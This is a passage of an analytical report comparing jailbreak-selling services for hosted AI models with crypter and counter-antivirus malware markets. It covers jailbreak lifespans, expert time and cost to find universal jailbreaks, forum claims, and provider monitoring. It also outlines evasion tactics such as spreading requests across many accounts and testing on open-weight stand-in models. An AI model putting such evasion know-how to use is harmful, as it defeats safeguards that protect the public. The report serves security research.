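The self-trained detector also did poorly against two automated techniques that were absent from its training data, catching only 10% and 14% of the attempts that got harmful answers. A second system caught 51% and 79%. It separates a suspected jailbreak from the harmful request, combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, and checks how many kinds of harmful answer result. This resembles behaviour detection, because it tests what a jailbreak does rather than how it looks. The second system was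 less accurate on familiar jailbreaks, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to find new ones for human analysts, who could add them to the main detector's training data.

These results suggest that public jailbreaks changed much more slowly in 2023 than crypter stubs do. The detector still caught 94.5% of the jailbreaks after nine months without an update, whereas crypter sellers expect a new stub to get past every current antivirus engine on its first day.

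Paid services may be harder to detect than the jailbreaks in this study. The researchers made about 3,000 of the 3,900 prompts by combining 76 jailbreaks from a public website, sampled according to users' votes, with different harmful requests. The data therefore simulate what people were using rather than record any provider's traffic. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. That assumption fits someone who copies a popular prompt better than it fits a seller whose income depends on getting past the latest patch.

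Retraining cannot make a classifier block every jailbreak. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of AI guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof does not establish how much work it will take to find the next jailbreak, which matters more to a seller with monthly subscribers.

### False positives as the price of a patch

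A good signature for a crypter stub causes legitimate users very little trouble, because ordinary programs do not contain the same code. A patch for a jailbreak can cause them more. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often want the same answer, and the classifier has to allow or block a request without certainty about which of them sent it.

Anthropic prohibits malware development and ways of getting past antivirus products, such as packing, so Fable 5 should refuse to help write a crypter. Anthropic considers debugging and fixing simple vulnerabilities harmless and wants to allow them, but the new classifier produces more false positives on this kind of work. Anthropic does not say how many more.

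When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. This happened to Resilient Cyber's author while using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks, and the author says many security professionals complain that the classifiers interfere with legitimate work. A jailbreak seller gets the same notification, and so can learn from the first blocked request that a patch is live.

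Piet and colleagues' results illustrate the trade-off between catching jailbreaks and blocking harmless requests. Their fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 98% at a rate of 1%. For every million harmless requests, the higher rate would block 10,000 instead of 1,000. With weekly retraining, the detector caught 99.7% at the lower rate and 99.8% at the higher one, so the higher rate added little. A provider that updates its classifier often may therefore be able to catch more jailbreaks while blocking fewer harmless requests.

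That result comes from jailbreaks with recognisable wording. The Fable 5 classifier had to block behaviour that defenders also need, and more training examples may not help it distinguish attackers from defenders. Anthropic says it will keep refining the classifier to reduce false positives. It also expects to block high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it can better identify legitimate users, which would let it relax the rules only for known security companies.

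## How long jailbreaks keep working, and how long a replacement takes

No published study has tracked paid jailbreaks from sale until half stopped working, so their half-life is unknown. Researchers have instead tested jailbreaks from public websites or a bug bounty company's catalogue on successive model versions. Their results suggest that many jailbreaks work for months and then fail together when a provider adds a new safeguard. The time it takes to find a replacement varies even more. Government experts needed ten minutes for one model in 2025 and more than seven hours for another, while thousands of hours of testing before the release of Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak.

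### Public jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreaks shared between December 2022 and December 2023, mainly on Reddit, Discord and websites for exchanging prompts. They sorted similar prompts into families and tested 55 prompts from the 11 major families and 129 from the rest. They tried each prompt on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, with questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted. The subjects included fraud and malware, but also legal advice, which the model often gave without a jailbreak.

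| Version of GPT-3.5 | Questions answered without a jailbreak | Average success of the 55 prompts | Best of the 55 | Average success of the 129 prompts | Best of the 129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

On the March version, 87 of the 184 prompts succeeded more than 80% of the time, and success rates changed very little between March and June. On the November version, 71% of the 55 prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time, including those that had worked best before. Three of the other 129 still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

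The November version answered about as many direct harmful questions as before, but adding an old jailbreak to a question now made an answer less likely. The model refused even simple arithmetic when the question came with a jailbreak. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. The safeguard seems to have worked much like an antivirus signature for a crypter's stub, which can cause an engine to flag a harmless calculator program because of the stub wrapped around it.

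The safeguard was also narrow, as an antivirus signature can be. Small changes of wording raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. The average success rate rose from 10.3% to 38.8% at most, so rewording repaired some jailbreaks much better than others. Improving on the original prompt usually took fewer than ten attempts, so a seller in late 2023 could probably have repaired a good jailbreak within a day.

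These results do not show how long each prompt worked. Some prompts were newer than the March version the researchers tested them on, and the loss of effectiveness could have happened at any time between June and November. One of the most effective prompts had been online for more than 240 days, but a prompt can stay online long after it stops working.

An old jailbreak could also keep working on an old version of the model. Shen and colleagues could still use the June version while testing the November one, so a seller could have kept using an old jailbreak until OpenAI withdrew the version it worked on. This may help explain why three of the four jailbreak-based services in the 2023 survey by Lin and colleagues were still available in March 2024.

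### Fortnightly tests in 2024

Testing every two weeks shows more clearly how suddenly jailbreaks fail. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, using jailbreak methods that don't require access to a model's internal workings. They sent requests to the general names "GPT-3.5" and "GPT-4", which OpenAI can redirect to a newer version without the customer doing anything.

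On GPT-3.5, almost every jailbreak method became less successful on 16 February 2024, which the researchers attributed to an update. Jailbreaks written by hand mostly stopped working, as did most of those that disguise the question. Three methods in which software generates new prompts held up much better. Success rates continued to fluctuate after the update, but by much less than in February.

The results for GPT-4 were steadier, with minor declines for only two methods. The general name "GPT-4" still pointed to a version from June 2023, so the jailbreaks were tested on much the same model throughout, though Chu and colleagues thought OpenAI might have made minor updates to it. The steadier results therefore don't mean that jailbreaks naturally last longer on GPT-4.

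Shen and colleagues had found that most public jailbreaks failed on the GPT-3.5 version released in November, three months before the February drop. The update switched the general name to a still newer version, 0125. Until then, customers who used that name had probably been getting a version older than November's. If so, OpenAI left them on a model that was easier to jailbreak for about three months after releasing a more resistant one.

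### The 0DIN counts

The most recent counts come from 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells a scanner for testing AI models. It runs its catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of the jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

The count for Opus 4.8 is 70% of the count for Opus 4.7, and the count for Fable 5 is 12% of the count for Opus 4.8. If 70% of jailbreaks survived each release, half would be gone after about two releases, whereas if only 12% survived, half would be gone about a third of the way to the next release. These half-lives differ by a factor of six, so the figures don't support a single rate of decay.

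The counts also come from different models with different safeguards, and Fable 5's classifiers were unusually strict. Hall does not say whether the 11 jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 were among the 91 that worked on Opus 4.8, so some of the 11 may have failed on Opus 4.8.

A catalogue of this kind also favours the newest model, because researchers found the jailbreaks on earlier models. On the day Fable 5 was released, the catalogue contained none developed against it. 0DIN requires researchers to disclose jailbreaks responsibly, which may have given Anthropic time to prepare for some of them. Jailbreaks that a seller keeps secret could last longer.

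Hall calls 11 a minimum because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after its release. 0DIN's scorecard for the model, *claude-fable-5*, records 33 successes in 5,049 attempts over three scans, or 11 in 1,683 per scan, so 0DIN seems to have finished running its catalogue. The suspension interrupted the search for new jailbreaks, which Hall expected tens of thousands of researchers to take up once the model returned.

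0DIN sells the kind of test that produced these results, so it has a commercial interest in them. But Hall credits Anthropic for the decline, and that explanation doesn't make a scanner seem more necessary than it is.

The trend is less consistent when the comparison includes earlier models. The table uses 0DIN's scorecards *claude-opus-4*, *claude-opus-4-5* and *claude-opus-4-6* from March 2026, and *claude-opus-4-7* and the Fable 5 scorecard from June.

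| Model | Successes in all scans | Attempts in all scans | Share that succeeded | Score 0DIN gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 260 | 6,160 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 1,065 | 30,404 | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3,246 | 60,808 | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1,515 | 24,908 | 6.1% | 7.7% |
| Fable 5 | 33 | 5,049 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The share of successful attempts rose from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, possibly because the catalogue was growing, and then fell. 0DIN made 1,232 attempts per test on Opus 4, about 1,380 on Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 1,683 on Fable 5. If researchers had found the new entries on the Claude models then on sale, those models would have looked more vulnerable.

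The 7.7% score for Opus 4.7 matches Hall's count of 130 if the catalogue held 1,683 jailbreaks, in which case the 91 for Opus 4.8 would be 5.4%. But the Opus 4.7 scorecard also gives an average of 11.26% across its scans, and its totals work out to 6.1%. The range of these figures for one model is wider than the gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so the fall from 130 to 91 could partly reflect how 0DIN ran or scored its tests. The fall to 11 is too large to dismiss in that way.

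OpenAI's models show no such fall. In July 2026, 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* listed 477 successes in 1,385 attempts on GPT-5.2 (34%), 492 in 1,385 on GPT-5.4 (36%) and 617 in 1,697 on GPT-5.6 (36%). A seller relying on this catalogue would have lost very little when OpenAI released either later model.

By September the average across all the models 0DIN had scanned was 7.2%, down from 18.0% in July. The drop doesn't mean that more than half of the jailbreaks had stopped working, because the September ranking covered 26 models instead of 22, and the two Meta models with the highest rates in July, 62% and 46%, no longer appeared in the top five. The count for GPT-5.4 was still 492 of 1,385, probably because 0DIN had not scanned it again. Repeating the same scan on the same model every month would measure far more directly how long a jailbreak keeps working. Customers of 0DIN's scanner can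 run recurring scans and see a 90-day trend.

### Why jailbreaks fail in steps

Sudden losses would be expected from the way providers prepare a new model. Between releases, staff and outside testers collect jailbreaks, and the provider tries to make the next model resist them. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, against jailbreaks from previous testing periods. Months of fixes can then reach customers on a single day. A new classifier, such as the one in place when Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, can have a similar effect between releases.

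The fortnightly tests are the best evidence for this pattern because they recorded a large drop at one update. The earlier tests on GPT-3.5 also fit it, but they covered only three versions, so they cannot rule out a gradual loss between June and November 2023. Some new versions made almost no difference, including the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and, in 0DIN's tests, OpenAI's 2026 releases. The drops therefore seem to follow new safeguards, whether or not these arrive with a new model.

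Attackers may make progress between one step and the next, because a model can become easier to jailbreak even if nobody updates it. The security company F5 scores models every month in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, where a higher score means better security. GPT-5.4 Nano's score fell from 91.49 to 74.73 between two editions in 2026. Newer attacks or a different way of scoring could explain the fall, so the model may not have changed.

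A jailbreak seller's wrapper needs only one jailbreak that works reliably, so the few prompts that still work matter more to the seller than the average success rate. Three of the 184 prompts still worked reliably on the November 2023 version, and a seller could have found them by trying prompts from Discord and FlowGPT. Customers would then have noticed a short interruption at most, even though average success had fallen by about four-fifths.

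Stubs tend to fail one at a time, when an antivirus company obtains a sample. A new AI safeguard can disable many sellers' jailbreaks on the same day, including jailbreaks the provider has never seen, if they resemble known ones. Those sellers then all need a replacement at once, and whoever finds one first can take customers from the others.

Public jailbreaks in 2023 also lasted much longer than stubs. They worked almost as well on the June version of GPT-3.5 as on the March version, released three and a half months earlier, while at least half of the new malware that Botacin and colleagues followed had lost its clean scan result within four days. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a file loses its clean result as soon as one of dozens of antivirus engines flags it, whereas a jailbreak only has to get past one provider. Even so, a gap this wide counts against the strong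 form of the claim, at least for 2023. No comparable measurement exists for 2026, when providers can retrain the classifiers on the best-protected models between releases.

Some research uses survival analysis to measure how long a model keeps refusing, rather than how many days a jailbreak keeps working. In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) sent each of 60 harmful prompts to three small open-weight models up to ten times. One model, Phi-3 Mini, complied with 52% of the prompts, with a median "time to jailbreak" of two attempts, which might take a few seconds. A longer survival time in this analysis is worse for the attacker, because it means the model refused more attempts.

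### How long experts take to find a new jailbreak

The other half of the cycle is the time a seller needs to replace a jailbreak. Nobody has timed sellers, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has timed its own experts. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, compared how long the institute's team took to find a universal jailbreak for different models:

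| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes, on the older model | More than 7 hours, on the newer model |
| Recent models from different providers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| The same model on different subjects | 10 minutes, on other harmful requests | 5 hours, on biological misuse |

The team had broken every model it had tried. Davies called time a rough measure. It is especially rough for comparing the older and newer models, because the team broke the older one in 10 minutes with a public jailbreak it already knew. Part of the fortyfold increase is therefore the difference between reusing a jailbreak and having to find a new one. Computer Weekly reported a similar rise, from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, based on a report the institute published that month. That rise probably reflects much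 of the same work.

Davies attributed the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak. This helps explain the differences between subjects, since companies had put most effort into preventing biological misuse. A typical customer of a jailbreak service wants phishing emails or malicious code, so a seller's task in 2025 may have been closer to the ten-minute job than the five-hour one.

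Providers have since strengthened their protection against cyber misuse, but experts could still break some models within a day. In spring 2026, the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, The Decoder reported. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. It also worked in longer, multi-step tasks, which a criminal would need for an attack.

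The testing of GPT-5.6 resembles the antivirus update cycle more closely than any other published case. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time related to GPT-5.6 to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The institute still found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's report. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the ones it received, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Some of these replacements took about as long as a clean stub from an expensive crypter seller, who promises one within 4–12 hours.

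But the institute's testers have help that sellers lack. For their 2025 work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal policies. They could also read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations, and they could have some safeguards switched off to study the others. A seller has to work without this access, and repeated failures can get an account banned. What took the institute six hours might take a similarly skilled seller days or weeks, though nobody has tested this.

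Fable 5 has been much harder to break. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK institute, private companies and its own staff spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak. That total can't be compared directly with the six hours for GPT-5.5, because it combines the work of many people who may have repeated each other's attempts, but the outcomes clearly differ. Anthropic still expected people to find narrower jailbreaks, and both 0DIN and Amazon found them within days.

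Automation could make expert hours less relevant. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If sellers acquired something similar, they could replace jailbreaks the way some crypter services replace stubs, mostly automatically, on a server. Davies expected attacks to become more complex as defences improve, at least where determined people keep looking for them.

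### What a search costs

In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models with about 1,500 attacks made by combining mostly public techniques, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. From the results, it estimated what an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal attack, which gives an idea of a seller's costs.

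*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $58 if it works in every area tested, and $24 if it works only on cyber misuse. The researchers found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, and the researchers estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for either model in this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

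Kriminal, a jailbreak service that relies mainly on Grok, has a plan that costs $59.99 a month, so one customer on that plan would bring in enough to pay for a search for a new Grok jailbreak. It would take more than 230 such customers to cover the $14,000 for Fable 5, and the "hacker AI" whose leaked code Positive Technologies studied had only about 200 paying customers. A small seller could therefore afford to replace a Grok jailbreak every week, but might not be able to afford even one for Fable 5.

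The comparison is only approximate because Kriminal's code listed older Grok models and the estimates assume that the seller already has tools like FAR.AI's. The estimates also assume a fairly unskilled attacker who does not adjust each attempt after a refusal. Skill can make a large difference. With expert guidance, the number of universal jailbreaks rose about tenfold on some models. The UK institute's experts took only hours to break GPT-5.6, which is of the same generation as a model that withstood FAR.AI's whole collection.

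0DIN's results for GPT-5.6 also look very different, and 36% of its catalogue succeeded. 0DIN does not specify which version it scanned, and its catalogue may include many requests that are less dangerous than those FAR.AI used. Davies found that a model can have strong protection against weapons and hacking but much weaker protection elsewhere.

Finding prompts also takes time, even when little money is involved. In 2023, Shen and colleagues identified 28 user accounts that had kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days, with an average of nine prompts each, or at most about one every 11 days. Nearly four-fifths of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once, which suggests that only a small group keeps jailbreaks up to date. Most of these people were hobbyists with no customers waiting, so a paid seller might work faster.

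### Claims of a bypass within a day

Sellers and forum users say they can produce jailbreaks much faster. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), by ZeroFox, a company that monitors criminal forums, describes a Russian-speaking forum user who claimed on 10 June 2026 to have bypassed Fable 5, one day after its release. The user posted a demonstration and a complete file with explanations. ZeroFox does not report testing the jailbreak.

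The claim concerned the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it before a conversation begins. Bypassing those instructions would not necessarily defeat Fable 5's classifiers, which are separate systems. A bypass could still have unlocked some answers about security that the classifiers allowed.

On 8 June, the day before Fable 5 came out, another person claimed on Telegram to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, including Opus 4.8 and the latest versions of Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT. The post gave no prices and apparently no evidence. A third person, on another forum, said that cheap jailbreak prompts were being sold through Telegram channels and bots, and asked whether anyone had tried the jailbreak under discussion. Even people who follow this market closely seem unsure which products work.

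A bypass within a day is plausible. SC Media reported that in August 2025 at least three groups of researchers said they had jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its release, although OpenAI had tested the model for about 5,000 hours. The groups said they had obtained instructions for explosive devices. In one case the device was a Molotov cocktail, and getting instructions for that falls far short of the universal jailbreak that a subscription service would need.

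Public claims about Fable 5 had the same problem. Soon after the launch, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak and published the model's supposed system prompt. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic did not confirm the prompt was genuine and denied that Pliny's examples proved a jailbreak of its core safeguards. Hall thought this jailbreak had led to the government's order against Fable 5, but Anthropic later connected the order to the Amazon researchers' report.

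By 16 June, ZeroFox had found no one offering a Fable 5 jailbreak on Telegram. This is weak evidence that sellers had failed to find one, because Anthropic had suspended the model on 12 June, leaving them no access to sell. Someone with a working bypass on 10 June would have had about two days to use it before having to try it again on 1 July against a new classifier.

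## Where sellers test their products, and who can watch

A jailbreak seller who wanted to know whether an old bypass still worked on Fable 5 in July 2026 had to send it to Anthropic. A crypter seller can test a new stub privately. The seller installs the antivirus products that victims use, stops them from reporting to their makers, and alters the stub until they no longer flag it. The crypter seller loses only time on failed attempts, whereas the provider can log each failed jailbreak request and trace it to an account.

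The two markets differ most at this stage, though there are exceptions on both sides. Some antivirus products run partly on their makers' servers, where the makers can see tests. A jailbreak seller can practise on an open-weight model without the provider seeing it.

### Private scanners as a business

VirusTotal is convenient for testing a stub, but it stores every file, as heise online's *Operation Endgame* points out, and shares what it learns with security companies. Uploads can also reveal information about the tester. In September 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found many slightly different versions of a new malware program, HONESTCUE, all uploaded by a single VirusTotal user who may have been testing them against antivirus engines. From these uploads and other clues, the group concluded that the author was probably one person or a small team with modest skills, still experimenting.

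Counter-antivirus services sell the same kind of scan and promise not to share the file. According to Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*, an operator may have to maintain around 100 virtual machines (simulated computers) running different antivirus products, update them regularly and stop the products from reporting back to their makers. Some experienced criminals ran their own scanners. Rove Digital, an Estonian group that made money from fake ad clicks, had one by 2009.

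Scan4You, which opened that year, became the largest known service. It checked files against more than 35 antivirus engines and charged 15 cents for one scan or $30 a month for 100,000. Some HackForums sellers charged $20 to pack one file, enough to buy 133 single scans, so testing added very little to the cost of a stub.

Trend Micro estimates that Scan4You earned about $15,000 a month in 2013, the equivalent of 500 monthly subscriptions. It thinks revenue may have doubled or tripled after that, although in its data, customers checked fewer web addresses from autumn 2013 until about April 2016. The number of file scans, which Trend Micro mostly could not see, may have grown during that time.

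Some of Scan4You's customers were major criminals. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* describes one who tested malware later used to steal about 40 million card numbers from US stores, costing one retailer about $292 million. Another helped develop Citadel, malware that infected over 11 million computers and caused more than $500 million in fraud losses. Citadel's developer built Scan4You's scans into the malware toolkit, so users could test a file without visiting the Scan4You website. This suggests that testing had become a routine part of making malware, though these criminals could perhaps have used another scanner.

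### How Trend Micro watched Scan4You

Scan4You told its customers that antivirus companies would receive no reports, which was mostly true of files. But from April 2012, customers could also check whether Trend Micro's product blocked a web address, and the product looked up each address on Trend Micro's servers.

That summer, Trend Micro's analysts were investigating an exploit kit, a tool that infects the computers of people who visit a compromised web page. They noticed that someone using computers in Latvia was checking the kit's web addresses minutes before criminals used them in attacks. The analysts traced the checks to Scan4You and recorded them for almost five years, until the service went offline.

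According to Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted*, the company could often block a malicious domain before its owner had used it. The checks also let Trend Micro compare Scan4You with its main competitors, VirusCheckMate and AVDetect, which sent Trend Micro the same kind of data. VirusCheckMate warned its customers that antivirus companies would receive the addresses. From 2014, Trend Micro passed its findings on Scan4You to the FBI.

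This is the closest parallel in the crypter market to testing a jailbreak on a hosted model. Customers used the same service to check files and web addresses, but Trend Micro could reliably watch only the checks that reached its servers. Whether it could see a check depended on where the detector ran, regardless of customers' wish for secrecy.

Secrecy also makes a private scan less accurate. A scanner that cuts antivirus products off from their makers' servers may report a stub as clean when a victim's connected product would detect it.

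### AVCheck

Police took down another service, AVCheck, on 27 May 2025. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls it one of the largest in the world and says the investigation produced evidence about its administrators and users. US, Dutch and Finnish authorities worked together on the case as part of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against malware services.

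The authorities also seized three domains used for related crypting services. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* describes the services as run by one syndicate, so customers could disguise their malware and test it through the same group. Investigators had confirmed what the sites sold by buying services undercover.

Court filings indicate how widely criminals used crypting services. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reports that the FBI linked one of the sites to the Ryuk ransomware group and to at least 37 other investigations across 29 of its field offices. This count covers only cases in which investigators recognised the service, so it probably understates the number of attacks.

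AVCheck may have kept its customers' files from antivirus companies for years, but its promise of privacy also failed, because it kept records that could identify the customers. According to TechNadu's *Operation Endgame*, the police exploited the administrators' mistakes to obtain a database of usernames, email addresses and payment details. They also put up a fake login page to warn returning users.

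In January 2026, Dutch police arrested a 33-year-old man at Schiphol Airport on suspicion of running AVCheck. SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands* reports that he had moved to the United Arab Emirates around the time of the takedown.

### Prosecutions and what followed

Courts have punished people who sold scans or packed files, even when customers carried out the attacks. The table lists the main cases.

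| Person | Business | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ruslans Bondars | Scan4You | 14 years in prison, 2018 |
| Goncalo Esteves | Refud.me, a reseller of Scan4You's scans | Two years in prison, 2018 |
| Oleg Koshkin | Crypting service for the Kelihos botnet | Four years in prison, December 2021 |
| Pavel Tsurkan | Crypting service for the Kelihos botnet | Pleaded guilty to aiding unauthorised access |
| Unnamed Ukrainian suspect | Crypting service with automated packing | Arrested June 2024 |
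| Unnamed Dutch suspect | AVCheck | Arrested January 2026 |

Bondars' long prison sentence reflects the scale of his customers' crimes. The court put the loss at $20.5 billion. Even if Scan4You had earned three times its estimated 2013 income every year it operated, its total revenue would have been only about $4 million.

Koshkin also received a longer prison sentence than Peter Levashov, who created Kelihos, the malware Koshkin disguised. SecurityWeek reports that Levashov was sentenced to time served after 33 months in custody. Koshkin got 48 months, according to *Russian National Sentenced for Providing Crypting Service for Kelihos Botnet* (Dissent, 2021). Levashov had pleaded guilty, whereas Koshkin went to trial, which may account for some of the difference.

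Police have also pursued customers. In June 2017, Europol, the EU's police agency, announced that an international operation against users of counter-antivirus and crypter services had led to six arrests and 36 interviews.

It is less clear whether these cases shrank the market. Trend Micro expected Scan4You's customers to move to VirusCheckMate, the only major competitor it knew was still online after AVDetect closed in 2016. But the number of web address checks on VirusCheckMate stayed roughly flat in May and June 2017, and Trend Micro concluded that most of Scan4You's customers had stopped using public services of this kind.

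That conclusion may be too strong. Trend Micro's published data covers only about two months after the closure and would have missed anyone who moved to a private scanner or only tested files. The Record reported that criminals had used the sites seized in 2025 for more than a decade. If that is true of AVCheck, it was already operating in 2017 and could have taken some of the customers.

After AVCheck was seized, *Operation Endgame Disrupts AVCheck, Forces Threat Actors to Seek Alternatives*, from the security company eSentire, identified five other services that criminals were using. One had advertised on a hacking forum 13 days before the seizure, so at least one alternative already existed. eSentire gives no figures for how many customers moved, so the total volume of testing could still have fallen.

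Crypter sellers also remained active. Intel 471 saw no decline in new crypter adverts in 2024, but it published that finding less than three months after the Ukrainian arrest, too soon to show a lasting effect. Recorded Future's survey is better evidence that the trade survived, because it covered 24 sellers active in the year to May 2026, which began around the time of the AVCheck seizure. These cases suggest that a takedown can remove a large service and expose its customers without ending private testing.

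### What an AI provider can see

Jailbreak sellers have no equivalent of AVCheck for hosted models. A paid scanner can install a copy of an antivirus product, but the providers of Gemini and Fable 5 do not release the models' files, so any service that tested jailbreaks on those models would have to send requests through somebody's account.

Google has published several examples of how it uses this view. In one case, its systems recognised in real time that more than 100,000 prompts were an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning ability, and reduced the risk. The people behind the campaign wanted to train another model, not find a jailbreak, but a large automated search for jailbreaks could look similar, with one customer or group sending many variations of the same request.

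A careful seller might send far fewer requests than the copying campaign did, since Shen and colleagues usually needed fewer than ten attempts to improve a weakened jailbreak. A handful of refused requests would be much harder to distinguish from an ordinary user's mistakes. Google's success against the copying campaign is therefore weak evidence of how often it notices a seller making a small repair.

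Google also disabled the accounts of a China-based group it calls UNC795, which used Gemini several days a week to fix code and research ways into other networks. The group's attempts to build prohibited tools had triggered Google's safety systems, and Gemini had refused to help. Google used what it learned from this and similar cases to strengthen its classifiers and the model.

An antivirus company can also learn from a captured stub, but it rarely sees the failed versions or who made them. An AI provider may have a record of every attempt, with times and payment details. It can train on the refused attempts even if the seller never finds a working jailbreak, and it can close the seller's account, and any others it links to the same person, before a sale.

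Google's reports describe cases in which monitoring worked, so they cannot show how much it missed. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that attackers had made no breakthrough in getting past leading models' core security. The same report describes attackers who posed as security experts to get past Gemini's safeguards. Sellers may not need a breakthrough, since FAR.AI jailbroke Gemini 3.1 Pro with mostly public techniques. A provider that looks mainly for sophisticated attacks could overlook such techniques.

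### Spreading requests over many accounts

Banning an account only works well if the account is hard to replace. Google reports that attackers now use software to register accounts in bulk, and that the software also completes the steps meant to prove that a person is present. In one case, a China-linked group tried to use a tool that signed up for premium AI accounts and immediately cancelled them. Google thinks this helps such groups access the best models while protecting their work from bans.

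Other groups combine accounts from several providers behind a single connection. They can then spread requests across the accounts so that none carries enough traffic to look suspicious. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI may each see only part of the seller's work. Buying or stealing other people's access has a similar effect.

The provider still receives every request, however. Google suggests that companies look for signs of the shared network equipment behind these pools, which could connect accounts that look unrelated. The provider could also compare prompts across accounts, because a seller who tests variations of one jailbreak through 50 accounts is still sending 50 similar prompts.

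Some criminals design their products to keep working after an account is banned. PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones, used Gemini to decide where to tap on an infected phone's screen. Its operators could replace the Gemini access key remotely without reinstalling the malware. Google disabled the accounts and other resources linked to it, but the operators could have continued with a new account if they could get one. The seller of a jailbreak wrapper can also replace the key on the wrapper's server, so a ban may remove the seller's account while the jailbreak still works.

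### Practising on an open-weight model

A seller who wants to avoid the provider's logs can develop a jailbreak on an open-weight model and try it on the hosted one only at the end. This works if the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measures how often that happens among small models.

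The researchers started with 75 base models, which had learned from large collections of text but had not yet had safety training. There were three separately trained models for each of 25 collections. The researchers then gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which made 150 finished models. They sent each finished model 3,212 jailbreak prompts and collected 20 responses to each prompt.

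A prompt counted as reliable if the model refused it at most 10% of the time. The table shows how often a prompt that was reliable on one model was also reliable on another.

| What the two models had in common | Share of reliable prompts that carried over |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 75.0% |
| The same text, but separately trained base models | 60.9% |
| Different text and different base models | 58.7% |

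Most of the loss came from changing the base model. Separate training on the same text reduced carry-over by about 14 percentage points, and changing the text as well reduced it by only about two more. A seller would therefore gain little from an open-weight model trained on similar text, and much more from one built from the same base model as the hosted product. Finding one might be possible if the provider also releases open-weight models.

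The best jailbreak also varied between models. The researchers compared 91 jailbreak templates, which can each hold different harmful requests. The most successful template was the same in 67% of model pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs with separately trained base models and the same text. A crypter seller who tests on the right antivirus product avoids this problem because the scanner runs the same engine as the victim's computer.

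But a stand-in can still save a seller many visible requests. The 90% threshold understates carry-over, because a prompt that works 92% of the time on one model and 88% on another counts as a failure. Chang and colleagues also took the tenth of the prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on others. Those prompts worked only about 7% less often on a model trained separately on the same text, and about 8% less often on one trained on different text. A seller could use a stand-in to reduce thousands of prompts to a short list, then test a few on the hosted model.

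These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The models had at most a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than commercial models have. They also shared a design and, in the main experiment, the same safety training, whereas a seller would usually move a jailbreak between models that differ in all these ways. The automated judge also missed many refusals. By its labels, the models failed to refuse 53% of the time on average, but a check of those labels reduced this to about 28%.

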